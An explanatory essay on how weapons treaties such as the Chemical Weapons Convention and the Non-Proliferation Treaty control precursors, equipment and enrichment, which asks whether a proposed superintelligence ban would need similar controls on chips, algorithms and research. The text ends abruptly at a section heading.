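# Precursor Controls in Weapons Treaties and the Question of Extending an AI Ban to Chips, Algorithms and Research

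## What a precursor control is

A precursor control is a rule on something people need to make a weapon. The name comes from chemistry, where a precursor is a substance that reacts to form another substance. Treaties that ban a weapon usually come with such rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has outlawed chemical weapons since 1997, covers the precursors of poison gas as well as the gas itself. Governments have similar rules for nuclear weapons, missiles and conventional arms, covering things such as uranium plants, machine tools and technical data. In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If governments adopted such a ban, they would have to decide whether it also needed rules on computer chips, algorithms and published research, and the weapons treaties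 are the main experience they could draw on.

### A solvent for ballpoint pens

Thiodiglycol is an ordinary industrial solvent, which a chemical trade magazine advertised in 1988 as a "versatile product". *Introducing THIODIGLYCOL a versatile product with a good balance of properties* (The Christian Science Monitor, 1988) lists uses in textile printing, photo developing solutions and ballpoint pen ink. Thiodiglycol is also one step away from sulfur mustard, the blistering agent better known as mustard gas. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, uses these two chemicals to illustrate how its lists of chemicals fit together in its *Guide to Schedules* (2018).

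Suppose a treaty banned mustard gas and nothing else. An inspector visits an ink factory and finds forty tonnes of thiodiglycol, which is both an ink solvent and a precursor of mustard gas. There is no mustard gas on the site, so there is no breach. The thiodiglycol may be for next year's ink, or someone may plan to convert it into mustard gas in another building after the inspector leaves. The inspector cannot tell which from the chemical itself, and the treaty gives the inspector no grounds to ask how much ink the factory sells, whether that much ink requires forty tonnes of solvent, or where last year's supply went.

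Something similar happened during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Probers Charge 2 in Sale of Poison Gas Ingredient*, American prosecutors in early 1989 charged a New Jersey executive and a Dutch businessman, Frans van Anraat, over thiodiglycol made by Alcolac, a Baltimore manufacturer. Investigators believed that 90 tons had reached Iran, enough for about 90 tons of mustard gas, and that more than 500 tons had reached Iraq through Jordan. The prosecutors described false export declarations, phony destinations and sham companies. Alcolac agreed to plead guilty to breaking an export law, though its officials said the chemical had gone to the Middle East without their knowledge. Tucker (2008), in *Trafficking Networks for Chemical Weapons Precursors*, re-examined the case after van Anraat's trial in the Netherlands made court documents public, and judged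 that smugglers' methods had not changed fundamentally in the two decades since.

The prosecutors had only an American export law to work with. The international rule of the time, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, banned using poison gas in war but not making it, let alone selling a solvent.

A record of purchases also does not establish a buyer's purpose. NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview* notes that Iran has imported thiodiglycol and other chemicals that could be used to make dyes, textiles and pesticides or in a weapons programme. Some observers have taken those imports as support for the claim that Iran had an offensive programme, but open sources do not independently confirm the more specific allegations about its stockpiles and delivery systems.

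### The chain behind a weapon

Making a mustard gas shell takes several steps. The maker has to know the chemistry and how to run it at scale, and needs materials such as thiodiglycol and equipment that resists corrosion. The maker then produces the gas and fills the shell. Other weapons follow roughly the same order, from knowledge to materials and equipment, then production, then the finished weapon. For a nuclear bomb, the materials step includes enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235. For an AI system, the equivalents would be research and algorithms, then chips, then the computation that trains the system, then the trained system.

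Export officials already work along this chain. According to the United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024), the Australia Group, an informal arrangement of countries that align their export controls on chemical and biological goods, started with precursors and later widened its controls. It now covers reaction vessels, storage tanks, heat exchangers, valves, pumps and filling equipment. Its *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) also covers related technology and software. Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, explains that "technology" in export control means the specific information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, whether supplied as technical data or as technical assistance. Both a blueprint and an engineer's advice over the telephone therefore count as technology.

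A *narrow ban* prohibits one end product or one act and nothing else. The Geneva Protocol was narrow, and so is the imaginary treaty against mustard gas alone. An *enabling technology* is a material, a piece of equipment or a body of knowledge that people need to make the banned thing but that is not itself banned. Export officials use "technology" more narrowly, to mean information but not goods. Thiodiglycol is an enabling technology under the imaginary treaty. An *upstream control* is a rule on an enabling technology at any step before the banned end product exists. The export law in the Alcolac case was an upstream control because it applied to thiodiglycol long before there was any gas.

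*Dual-use* describes anything with both civilian and weapons uses. Evans traces the idea to the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who sorted the cargo of ships in wartime into goods useful only in war, goods of no use in war, and goods useful in both war and peace. Belligerents argued mainly over the third group, and the problem grew. The 1909 Declaration of London turned Grotius's scheme into agreed lists but let each state move items onto the stricter ones by itself. By the end of the First World War, Evans writes, essentially all trade had become contraband. Almost anything contributes to a war if one goes back far enough in the supply chain, so helping to make a weapon is not by itself enough reason to control something.

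Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a precursor as any chemical reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical. It counts toxic chemicals *and their precursors* as chemical weapons, unless their holder intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. A busy ink factory can lawfully hold forty tonnes of thiodiglycol as a solvent, but the same forty tonnes are legally a chemical weapon if the owner intends to make mustard gas with them, even if nobody has opened a drum. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* stresses that this also applies to unlisted chemicals. Precursors therefore fall under the Convention's central prohibition itself, and because purpose and quantity determine whether a stock is lawful, the inspector has a legal basis for asking about ink sales.

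### How upstream controls arise

A precursor control can come about in three ways, and its origin determines which states have agreed to it and which of them can change it.

Negotiators can write the control into the treaty from the start, as they did with chemical precursors. The definition just quoted was already in the draft considered by the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and the Convention included it when it opened for signature in January 1993. Every state that joined accepted the precursor controls along with the rest of the treaty.

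States can also add controls later, under the treaty. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* has guidelines for putting a precursor on one of the Convention's three schedules, the lists that decide what states declare and what inspectors check, so the drafters plainly expected to weigh new candidates. The criteria include how important the chemical is in producing an agent and whether industry makes it in large commercial quantities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making nuclear material only if the receiving country accepts safeguards, meaning accounting and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty did not define that equipment. Evans describes how fifteen states, some of them not yet parties, met informally in Vienna from 1971 under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger and adopted a list in 1974. The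 list is an agreed reading of a treaty clause, not an amendment, and one could argue about whether it belongs inside the treaty or just outside it. Because its authority comes from the clause, it makes most sense to count it as a control added under the treaty.

The remaining route is outside the treaty, through supplier groups and national law. A supplier group is an informal club of exporting states that agree on common control lists. The Australia Group, for example, was founded in 1985, after chemical weapons were used in the Iran-Iraq War, because countries' export controls differed. The United States also acted alone. In July 1987 it put export controls on eight chemicals bound for Iran, Iraq and Syria, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Chemical Milestones*. Both steps came years before the Convention, so controls outside a treaty can precede it.

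The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) shows how much controls outside the treaty can add. It names 91 precursors, of which 40 carry a schedule number from the Convention, 25 are marked as absent from the schedules, and 26 have no entry in that column. The absent ones include phosphorus pentasulphide, several tons of which Iran imported in the mid-1990s according to NTI, and sodium fluoride, a common ingredient of toothpaste. The Convention's general rule, based on a chemical's intended purpose, still covers all of them, but its routine declarations do not, and the exporting countries evidently thought that left too much out.

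### How strict a control can be

In deciding how strictly to control something, a government can prohibit it, license it, require its declaration and allow inspection, or leave it alone. The chemical trade has examples of all four, and the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for Australian industry, shows what they mean for companies.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans mustard gas as a weapon and allows its peaceful use only for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes. In Australia, a laboratory needs a permit to make any amount of it.

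A licensing requirement means that people must get permission before acting. An Australian exporter of thiodiglycol, for example, needs written permission that names the quantity, the approved recipient and the destination. Officials process routine requests within about 15 working days and may take up to 35 for sensitive ones. They can refuse a licence, but Evans expects most applications to be approved, and he suggests thinking of export controls as enabling trade more than blocking it. Licensing also depends on truthful paperwork, and the Alcolac shipments got through on false documents.

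Under declaration with inspection, an activity needs no approval but must be visible. A country that belongs to the Convention declares its larger producers and users of thiodiglycol to the OPCW each year. Two or three inspectors may then visit a plant, usually on a week's notice in Australia, and spend two or three days comparing the plant and its records with the declaration and checking for undeclared chemicals from the most dangerous list. The Australian office counted an average of four such visits a year in the country since 1997, none of which raised an issue that needed further attention. This degree of control most directly answers the puzzle of the ink maker's drums, since the company must account for its solvent but can still make ink.

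Leaving something uncontrolled is also a choice. Australia requires plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of ordinary organic chemicals to notify the government, because they may have equipment that could produce warfare agents. It exempts breweries, distilleries and wineries, although they make large amounts of alcohol, which is an organic chemical.

Several of these degrees of control can apply to one substance. An Australian factory that uses more than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year needs a permit, appears in the national declaration, may receive inspectors, and needs further permission to export any. Below one tonne, it needs no permit but must still report once a year. How strictly thiodiglycol is controlled therefore depends on who holds it, how much they have, and what they want to do with it.

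### The question for AI

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced technology, released a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would stay in place until most scientists agree that developers will keep the work safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, a somewhat lower bar than "all cognitive tasks", and favours AI tools for health, energy and education instead. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. In form it is a narrow ban,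 because the statement covers an end product and does not mention chips, algorithms or publication. But the same chips can train a permitted medical model or a forbidden system, and a paper on cheaper training helps with both. Nobody has had to settle in practice whether controls on chips, algorithms and publication would have to follow, by which route, or how strict they would be, because no treaty in force bans the development of superintelligence or any other kind of AI. Such agreements exist only as drafts and proposals.

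## Chemical weapons: how the treaty reaches precursors

The Chemical Weapons Convention applies two layers of rules to the ink maker's forty tonnes of solvent. The first is the ban itself, which covers every toxic chemical and every precursor and depends on what the holder means to do with them. The second is a system of reports and inspections, which covers some large chemical plants and the chemicals on three lists, called schedules. The schedules don't define what is banned, though they are easy to mistake for the ban. The drafters seem to have expected this confusion, because they wrote above the schedules, in the annex that the OPCW publishes, that these "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

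### A ban that depends on purpose

Lawyers call the ban's central rule, which tests purpose, types and quantities, the *general purpose criterion*. Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* lists the permitted purposes: industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not rely on poisoning anyone; and law enforcement, including riot control. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, whatever its origin or method of production.

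The treaty can apply to many ordinary substances. Chlorine, which German troops released at Ypres in 1915, is on none of the three schedules, and waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water. If a commander sets aside cylinders of it to gas a village, they become chemical weapons under the treaty without any amendment.

The drafters also put precursors into the definition because a treaty limited to finished agent would have missed binary weapons, which governments already knew how to build. A binary weapon keeps two chemicals apart inside the shell and lets them react only after firing, so an army with a full stock of binary shells may own no finished nerve agent. Article II therefore counts the key component of such a system as a precursor, and the guidelines for the strictest schedule apply to the last production step "regardless of whether this stage takes place in facilities, in munitions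 or elsewhere".

Inspectors cannot observe intent, so proof depends largely on the types and quantities of chemicals involved. A stock far larger than a firm's sales can explain is some evidence of a prohibited purpose, but a modest diversion from a large, legitimate trade leaves much less evidence.

Each member must make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its own citizens abroad, to do what the Convention forbids to states. Article VI also obliges each member to ensure that all toxic chemicals and precursors within its jurisdiction, whether scheduled or not, serve only permitted purposes. The same paragraph requires members to accept routine checks by the OPCW only on scheduled chemicals and certain kinds of plant.

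The Convention's rules on factories reach less far up the production chain than its rules on chemicals. Members had to close and destroy their chemical weapons production facilities, normally within ten years of the Convention's entry into force. The term covers equipment for the final stage of production, which involves a Schedule 1 chemical or another weapons chemical with almost no lawful use, and places that filled weapons. It does not cover the earlier steps. A government had to declare a plant that had once made thiodiglycol for an army's mustard gas, with dates and quantities going back to 1946, but the plant could keep making thiodiglycol for ink.

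### The three schedules and the plants outside them

Schedule 1 lists chemicals with little or no peaceful use, including sarin, VX, mustard gas and two natural poisons, ricin and saxitoxin. It also has four entries for precursors, which are usually one production stage away from a finished agent. A member state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It makes them mainly at one small approved facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 litres. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare this to the OPCW.

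Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists three toxic chemicals. Part B lists precursors, including thiodiglycol. *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a chapter on trade under the treaty by the OPCW officials Rautenbach and Kumar, gives a flame retardant as another example. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that may also serve as weapons or precursors but that industry makes in bulk. They include phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics, and triethanolamine, which goes into cosmetics and cement.

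The Convention also covers plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals (most carbon compounds) not listed in its schedules. These products are mostly harmless. As in Australia's rules, the concern is the equipment, which gives the plants what UK government guidance (2016) calls "versatile production capabilities". The rules are tighter for chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many warfare agents.

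| Group | Examples | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection | Transfers to non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g made for research or medicine; any amount made for protective purposes | Every declared facility | Forbidden |
| Schedule 2, part A | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg | Forbidden since April 2000 |
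| Schedule 2, part A | Amiton and PFIB, two toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Forbidden since April 2000 |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Forbidden since April 2000 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, triethanolamine | 30 tonnes made | 200 tonnes made | Allowed with an end-use certificate |
| Other organic chemicals | Most products of the organic chemical industry | 200 tonnes made in total, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | No specific limit |

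Factories must declare the Schedule 2 chemicals they use as well as those they make. For Schedule 3 and the other organic chemicals, only makers must declare, so a factory that buys phosgene and turns it into plastic does not have to declare this to the OPCW. In an end-use certificate, the receiving government states that the chemical will be used only for permitted purposes and will not be transferred to a third country, and lists the quantities, the uses and the names of the users.

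Under the treaty's criteria, a chemical's commercial use often outweighs its danger. Phosgene has killed people in war and meets the first criterion for Schedule 3, that someone has produced, stockpiled or used it as a weapon. It would also meet the matching criterion for Schedule 1, but it is in Schedule 3, which has the lightest controls, because industry depends on it. Thiodiglycol is not a poison gas, but it has stricter rules than phosgene because it is so important in making mustard gas and industry needs far less of it.

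Inspections become lighter in the same order. At a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours, must have access to relevant records, and are explicitly tasked with checking that nobody has diverted the chemical to a banned use. At a Schedule 3 plant, they have 24 hours and see the records only if the host government agrees that this would help. Their particular aim is to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present. They still compare the plant's activity with its declaration, but the rules do not give them the task of tracing where Schedule 3 chemicals such as phosgene went.

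### One ink factory at three sizes

Under the Convention, a factory that mixes the same amount of thiodiglycol into ink every year is *processing* it, because mixing is a physical step that leaves the chemical unchanged. *Consumption* means turning the chemical into something else. Both count towards the Schedule 2 thresholds, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. The Convention binds states, so the factory's own duties come from national law, which may be stricter, as Australia's is.

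At 0.5 tonnes a year, the factory is below the one-tonne threshold, so its government need not name it to the OPCW and it will not face routine inspections. The ban still applies to it in full, and its solvent may also count towards the national totals that each member reports for thiodiglycol, which include imports and exports by country.

At 5 tonnes, the government must declare the site. It reports the past year's activity within 90 days of the year's end, and the coming year's plans at least 60 days before that year begins. If the factory decides mid-year on extra work with thiodiglycol, the government must report the change at least five days before the work starts. The declaration gives the owner and address, describes what the plant does, and lists the total amounts the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. It also states the chemical's purpose, down to the types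 of product. For solvent the factory sold on, it records whether the buyer was another manufacturer, a trader or a foreign country. The site still gets no routine inspections, because it is below the ten-tonne threshold.

At 12 tonnes, the factory must do all this and also admit inspectors. The first visit should take place within a year of the first declaration. The inspectors look at how much thiodiglycol the site stores, how toxic its products are, and how easily someone could convert the plant to make or fill weapons, and use this to decide how often to return. Within 90 days of the visit, the government and the OPCW normally conclude a written agreement on how later inspections will run. The site can receive at most two routine inspections a year, each with at least 48 hours' notice. Inspectors can follow the thiodiglycol from the delivery area through the pipes to storage and waste,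 and they take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for every chemical on Schedule 2 (UK government, 2025). The OPCW therefore knows about a wide range of factories that it does not have to visit. A factory also cannot leave the system by cutting back for one year, because the thresholds apply to the previous three calendar years as well as the year ahead. If the 12-tonne factory dropped to half a tonne next year, its government would go on declaring it, and inspectors could go on visiting, for three years.

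Whichever of the three sizes it is, the factory may not sell thiodiglycol to a buyer in a country outside the Convention. It may sell its pens there, because members agreed that the ban does not cover products with only a little of a Schedule 2 chemical in them, or consumer goods in retail packaging.

### What routine checks can miss

For Schedule 3 plants and other organic chemical plants, the Convention caps the inspections a country can receive each year at three plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, or twenty, whichever is lower. A country with 40 declared sites can have five inspections. A country with 340 sites reaches the maximum of twenty, and a country with 1,000 also gets at most twenty, which covers 2 per cent of its sites. A computer program helps pick the sites at random. In a very large industry, a single plant that cheated would face little risk of a routine inspection.

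Rautenbach and Kumar describe long-standing gaps between what exporting and importing members report for the same trade. Many have innocent causes, such as a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January, a clerk who mistakes the unit of weight, or two governments that treat mixtures differently. In 2008 the members agreed on what "import" and "export" mean in these reports. When figures clash, the OPCW's staff write to both governments and encourage them to consult each other. This is useful, but a real diversion would at first look like another clerical error.

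The Convention has a stronger tool for cases that routine checks miss, the challenge inspection. Any member can request one at a site in another member state, declared or not, but must explain its concern about a possible breach. The host government may learn the location only twelve hours before the inspectors land. If the request is abusive, the OPCW's Executive Council can consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well the procedure works.

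### How the lists have changed

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter collapsed in the English city of Salisbury after exposure to a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied involvement. No Novichok agent was on a schedule at the time, but the ban still covered them, contrary to the impression some commentary gave. The agent used in Salisbury was a chemical weapon under Article II because poisoning a man is not a permitted purpose.

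Even so, the lists needed changing. In November 2019 the members' annual conference approved additions to Schedule 1, which took effect on 7 June 2020. According to the revised edition of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), the additions were three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, and this was the first amendment to the Annex on Chemicals since the Convention entered into force. Before the change, a government could have kept a few kilograms of an unlisted Novichok agent for what it described as protective research, without having to report the stock as a scheduled chemical. Afterwards the agent counted towards the one-tonne ceiling, its production had to be declared and was subject to inspection, and any transfer between members needed 30 days' notice. This made a large difference to outside inspectors, although making the agent as a weapon was already illegal.

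The Convention makes it fairly easy to change its schedules. An amendment to its articles needs the support of a majority of all members with no vote against, and then ratification by every state that voted in favour. For a change to the schedules, the Director-General evaluates the proposal and the Executive Council makes a recommendation. A proposal that the Council supports passes unless a member objects within 90 days. If a member objects, the full conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The result binds all members without further ratification. Even so, the decision to add new entries came twenty months after the Salisbury attack, and the entries took effect six months later.

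That delay matters more if new agents appear faster. Software that proposes molecules might suggest toxic candidates faster than 193 member states can discuss them. A state that made one as a weapon would immediately break the Convention, because its definition of a toxic chemical includes new substances, but declarations and inspections would have to wait until the chemical was added to the list. The Convention provides for a Scientific Advisory Board to inform members of such developments, and members hold a general review about every five years.

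In December 2021 the members narrowed a permitted purpose without changing the schedules or putting any new substance under declaration. The change concerned the aerosolised use of drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl and its relatives. Russian forces had pumped an agent of this type into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a hostage crisis, and well over a hundred hostages died. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, so a government could argue that such use was legal. The conference decided, with Russia among those voting against, that aerosolised use of these drugs is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Hospitals can still use them as anaesthetics and painkillers.

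### Did the treaty grow to include precursors?

The Convention did not follow the common account of arms control, in which a treaty begins with the weapon and extends back along the supply chain as members discover that the ban will not hold without further controls. If it had, it would be a strong precedent for expecting a ban on superintelligence to spread to chips and research.

The Chemical Weapons Convention covered precursors from the start. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) already included them, in the same words as the final Article II. The treaty that states signed in January 1993 also contained the three schedules and the rules for unscheduled organic chemicals, the part of the system furthest from any weapon.

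The OPCW's consolidated edition records three changes to the text since then, apart from corrections of errors, and none of them adds a precursor. The first, in 1999, helped hospitals and diagnostic laboratories by dropping the 30-day wait for tiny shipments of saxitoxin. The second, in 2005, added a paragraph to the rules on converting old weapons plants to peaceful work. The third, the Schedule 1 amendment that followed Salisbury, added entries only to the part of the schedule for toxic chemicals.

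Some controls did arrive in stages, but the drafters had set the timetable in advance. The ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members began after three years. Inspections of unscheduled plants were to begin in the fourth year unless the members decided otherwise. The drafters also left one opening for tighter control by instructing the conference to consider, after five years, whether sales of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members needed further measures. More than two decades after the Convention took effect, Rautenbach and Kumar still describe a system of end-use certificates with no prohibition, so the members apparently did not extend the control.

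Gradual extension better describes the longer period from the Geneva Protocol, which banned only use, to the 1993 Convention, which also covered development, production, stockpiling and precursors. By the time negotiators finished the Convention, states had seen in the Iran-Iraq War what a ban on use could not stop. They wrote what they had learned into a new treaty rather than extending the old one.

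### Article XI and what industry accepted

Article XI also limits the controls by requiring members to apply the Convention in a way that avoids hampering economic and technological development. Members have the right to research, make, trade and use chemicals, and they undertake to allow "the fullest possible exchange" of chemicals, equipment and scientific and technical information for permitted purposes. They may not keep restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the Convention and impede peaceful trade or the spread of chemical knowledge. They also may not use the Convention to justify measures it does not provide for or permit.

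The Convention's schedules list substances, not publications, so a chemist can publish on the properties of phosphorus compounds without asking the OPCW. But a state that taught another how to build a gas weapon would break the ban on assisting anyone with forbidden work. Article XI gives members an argument against controls that go beyond the schedules, and some developing countries have used it against export lists like the Australia Group's.

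The chemical industry accepted yearly reports on its customers and products, foreign inspectors on site, sampling at its plants, and a ban on selling certain goods to certain countries. In return, the treaty requires inspectors to work in the least intrusive way that still does the job, and an entire annex protects confidential information. Producers of Schedule 3 chemicals report their output in broad bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so a competitor who saw the figures would learn little. Plants that make only hydrocarbons or explosives need not appear on the list of other organic chemical plants, which spares much of the petroleum industry. A firm that keeps good records can also prepare a declaration with moderate effort. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Global Chemical Industry Compliance Programme for Implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a handbook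 for companies, has firms ask whether they handle a relevant chemical, whether they do anything reportable with it, and whether the amount and concentration exceed the threshold, stopping at the first "no".

Firms also had a commercial reason to want their governments to join the treaty. Once the Schedule 2 rule took effect, a company in a non-member state could not trade thiodiglycol with members, which soon included most of the world's countries. Rautenbach and Kumar credit the trade measures with promoting universal membership. The pressure was already visible in the United States, where the main association of chemical manufacturers backed ratification. After a hard Senate debate, the country ratified on 25 April 1997 (BIS 2025), four days before the Convention entered into force.

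## Nuclear weapons: from the bomb to uranium enrichment

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 fits the common account, in which a ban spreads back along the supply chain, much better than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Its negotiators banned the bomb for most states, required inspections of nuclear material, and left nearly everything else open. Over the next four decades governments added controls, mostly outside the treaty and usually after some country had found a way past the existing ones. They have never agreed on whether a country without nuclear weapons has a right to enrich uranium, although enrichment is the hardest part of making a uranium bomb.

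### What the treaty bans and what it protects

The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article II, all other members promise not to make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Article III obliges them to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on all their nuclear material. Article IV protects their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the members promise each other the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for those purposes.

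The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), does not contain the words "uranium" or "enrichment". It refers instead to "special fissionable material", which the IAEA's founding statute defines to include enriched uranium and plutonium. A member without nuclear weapons may therefore run an enrichment plant under safeguards, as Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil do.

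Safeguards work much like an audit. The state reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors check the records, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has moved it between visits. Their task is to detect diversion to weapons, but they have no power to stop it. The treaty also sets no limit on enrichment, so holding properly declared uranium enriched to 60%, close to bomb grade, is not a breach.

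### How much of the work comes early

About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while a bomb typically uses about 90%. Most modern plants enrich uranium in centrifuges, which spin it as a gas so that the heavier atoms drift outwards. Each centrifuge raises the concentration only a little, so operators connect many in chains. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

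Engineers measure the effort in *separative work*. The physicist Paul Dirac laid the basis for it in 1941, according to FAS's *Separation Theory*, from the Federation of American Scientists, by assigning a value to a quantity of gas according to its composition. The value of one kilogram in which a fraction x is uranium-235 is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

This function is zero at 50% and rises towards purity in either direction. Separative work is the value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what enters it:

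S = P V(p) + W V(w) − F V(f)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their uranium-235 fractions. The result is in kilograms, and engineers call each of these kilograms a separative work unit. Course notes from MIT treat the cost of enrichment as proportional to the number of units.

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 from natural uranium containing 0.711%, and its waste contains 0.3%. To balance the uranium-235, it needs (0.9 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms of feed, and it discards about 217. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed. The separative work is therefore 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units.

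The table divides enrichment into steps and shows how much of the work is complete when the uranium reaches each level. The last column gives the time a plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would still need to make enough for one bomb. It uses the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%.

| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at this level per kg at 90% | Work done (units) | Share of total | Days left to one bomb's worth |
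|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 | 0% | 391 |
| 3.67% | 30.2 kg | 140 | 73% | 106 |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 | 92% | 32 |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 189 | 98% | 8 |

These figures assume an ideal plant that loses no material and can switch between enrichment levels without delay. They also assume that the later steps leave behind uranium at the natural level, which the plant reuses as feed. If the operator strips those leftovers down to 0.3% as well, the share of the enrichment work done by 3.67% falls to 64% and the share done by 20% falls to 90%, while the share done by 60% stays at 98%.

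Most of the work of enriching uranium comes early because that is when most of the unwanted atoms are removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 unwanted atoms for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67% enrichment, 26 are left, and at 20%, only 4.

Civilian enrichment plants are also large by military standards. Fuel for a big power reactor takes roughly 100,000 separative work units a year, while the uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400. A plant that can supply one reactor could therefore make material for some eighteen bombs a year. A rule that applied only at 90% enrichment would take effect after almost all the work was done, which is the main technical reason governments tried to control enrichment itself.

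### The breakout condition

*Breakout time* is the time a state needs to go from a permitted position to the banned end product. For uranium, analysts usually stop the clock when there is enough 90% material for one bomb, although building the weapon takes longer. A limit on enrichment protects others only if

breakout time > time to detect + time to respond

If inspectors visit every month and other governments need five months to agree on sanctions or an attack, the breakout time has to exceed about six months. The plant in the table takes thirteen months starting from natural uranium, which is long enough. The breakout time is too short if the plant already has a large enough stock at 3.67%, and with a stock at 60% the state could finish before the next monthly visit.

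Negotiators can lengthen the breakout time by limiting the number of centrifuges, the size of the uranium stockpile or the level of enrichment. They can detect a violation sooner with more frequent inspections or continuous monitoring. Rules on uranium do little to speed up the response, which depends on how quickly governments can agree.

The condition also assumes that somebody is watching the right plant. If the plant is secret, detection may take years, and a generous margin at the declared sites doesn't help. A state may also withdraw openly, which Article X allows on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

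### The trigger list and India's test

The treaty does include one upstream control, the rule on "especially designed or prepared" equipment. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states that met under Claude Zangger, called its 1974 list of such equipment the *trigger list* because selling an item on it triggers safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* gives the committee's three conditions of supply. The buyer must promise not to use the goods for an explosion, accept IAEA safeguards on them, and impose the same conditions if it resells them.

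India showed how much this left out. On 18 May 1974, about two months before the committee agreed on its rules, India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied without safeguards, partly because the deal predated the IAEA. India had not joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it. France, a major supplier, had not joined either and took no part in the committee.

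American officials therefore wanted a forum with no formal tie to the treaty. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) traces the history of that forum, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through British government archives. The United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and the group first met in London in 1975. By 1977 it had fifteen members, including states from both sides of the Cold War. The IAEA published the group's guidelines in February 1978.

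The guidelines adopted the trigger list with small additions and applied it to sales to any state without nuclear weapons, including states outside the treaty. They required physical protection against theft and asked suppliers to show restraint in supplying enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The buyer of an enrichment plant needed the supplier's consent to use it to enrich uranium above 20%. This limit seems loose, since 92% of the work is done by that point, according to the table.

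The members could not agree on *full-scope safeguards*, under which a buyer must open all its nuclear activities to inspection, not only the imported item. Canada, Britain and the United States wanted this as a condition of sale, but France refused. Britain proposed a compromise in which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards, but the group did not adopt it. Under the published guidelines, a country could still buy a safeguarded reactor and build a secret plant beside it.

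### Thirteen years without a meeting

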